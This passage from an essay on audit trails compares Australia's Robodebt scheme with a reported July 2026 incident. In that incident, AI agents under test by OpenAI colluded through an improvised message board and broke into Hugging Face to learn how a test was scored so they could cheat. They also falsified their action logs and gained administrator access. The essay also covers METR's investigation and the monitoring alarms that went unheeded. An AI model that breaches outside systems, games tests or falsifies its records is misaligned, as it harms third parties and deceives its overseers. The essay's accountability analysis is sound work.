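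Mortgage Business reported that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. A record of whether each debt was based on averaged income would at least have shown quickly whom the government had to repay.

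The records that mattered most were the legal advice and the tribunal rulings. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions later struck down the use of averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department didn't appeal to a level where decisions were published. People who won had their own debts reconsidered, but everyone else kept receiving notices.

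A public log of approvals could have changed this if the entry for the launch had included the legal advice, and so could a published count of the tribunal cases the department had lost. The scheme continued until the Federal Court ruled against it in late 2019. The royal commission later called it "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

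### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned only a week after the event that its own agents were responsible.

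The two companies traced the incident to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

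OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three people spent six days at the company. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main sources were the contents of a message board that the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and written reasoning.

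From these they established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an internal research model and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Their written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without the scoring software detecting it.

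#### Testing whether the records were complete

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether any were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

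OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent in the set, but could not trace the remaining one. A result that good would have been unlikely if more than 5% of messages had come from agents outside the set.

Without this test, the investigators would have based their report on less than a third of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation. The test can't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere, though METR found signs that such traffic was a small minority.

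#### What METR could not settle

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified the log of their actions. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials meant to fool the test's scoring software, but METR couldn't rule out subtler falsification. A hash chain would not have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when written, but a second record that the agents could not access might have.

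Records from before 6 July were also missing. METR writes that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the storage software that day, erasing all earlier messages on the board. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage on 5 July. Both accounts can be true if the company kept a copy, but METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. Agents had also gained administrator access to the message board's system by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board, but can't rule it out.

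The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

The decisions also couldn't be repeated, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't change an instruction and see whether an agent would still have joined the attack. Their account of the agents' motives relies on what the agents wrote, which may be incomplete.

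The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and at one point it missed a large amount of data and nobody noticed for some time. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but isn't confident it would have detected a lie.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response, so METR could not investigate who had let the tests continue. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting choices, though it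 stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI's report partly answers the question about the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents that were already using a message board in the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI paused such tests after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the agents set up the new board. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Forlini notes that OpenAI has still not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

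A better audit trail would have given each agent its own credentials instead of letting many share one. It would have timestamped every action and stored a copy of the records outside the test environment. These changes would have saved METR days of work, but they would have prevented the break-in only if somebody had read the records in June and stopped the tests.

### Recurring causes of failure

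In each case the organisation under suspicion held most of the records and controlled who saw them. Hugging Face was in a much stronger position than any sub-postmaster because it had logs of its own. People affected by official decisions also need records they hold themselves, such as a signed receipt or a copy of their file.

Evidence was also sometimes gone by the time people needed it. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which has also led to appeals. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the problem, and that campaigners had to piece together how it worked. The Post Office was nevertheless opposing the first appeal. In Australia, people who wanted to disprove a debt might have had to find payslips from 2010. If a public body can reopen a decision after ten years,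 it should have to keep the evidence for that long.

Outsiders often had no right to ask the important questions. METR worked by invitation. Australia had to set up a royal commission, which heard 115 witnesses, to learn how officials had handled the legal warnings. The Standard reported that the commission's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making. Such a body would be most useful if it could demand records without waiting for a scandal or a complaint.

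The hardest problem is that organisations ignored findings they already had, such as the memo from the Dutch authority's lawyer, the Australian government's tribunal defeats and OpenAI's June alarm. Cryptography can prove that a warning existed, but it can't make anyone act on it. An agency's software could log every adverse ruling and block similar decisions until a named official signs a reason for continuing. Under that rule, the first tribunal defeat over income averaging would have either stopped the debt notices or recorded which minister or official decided to keep sending them.
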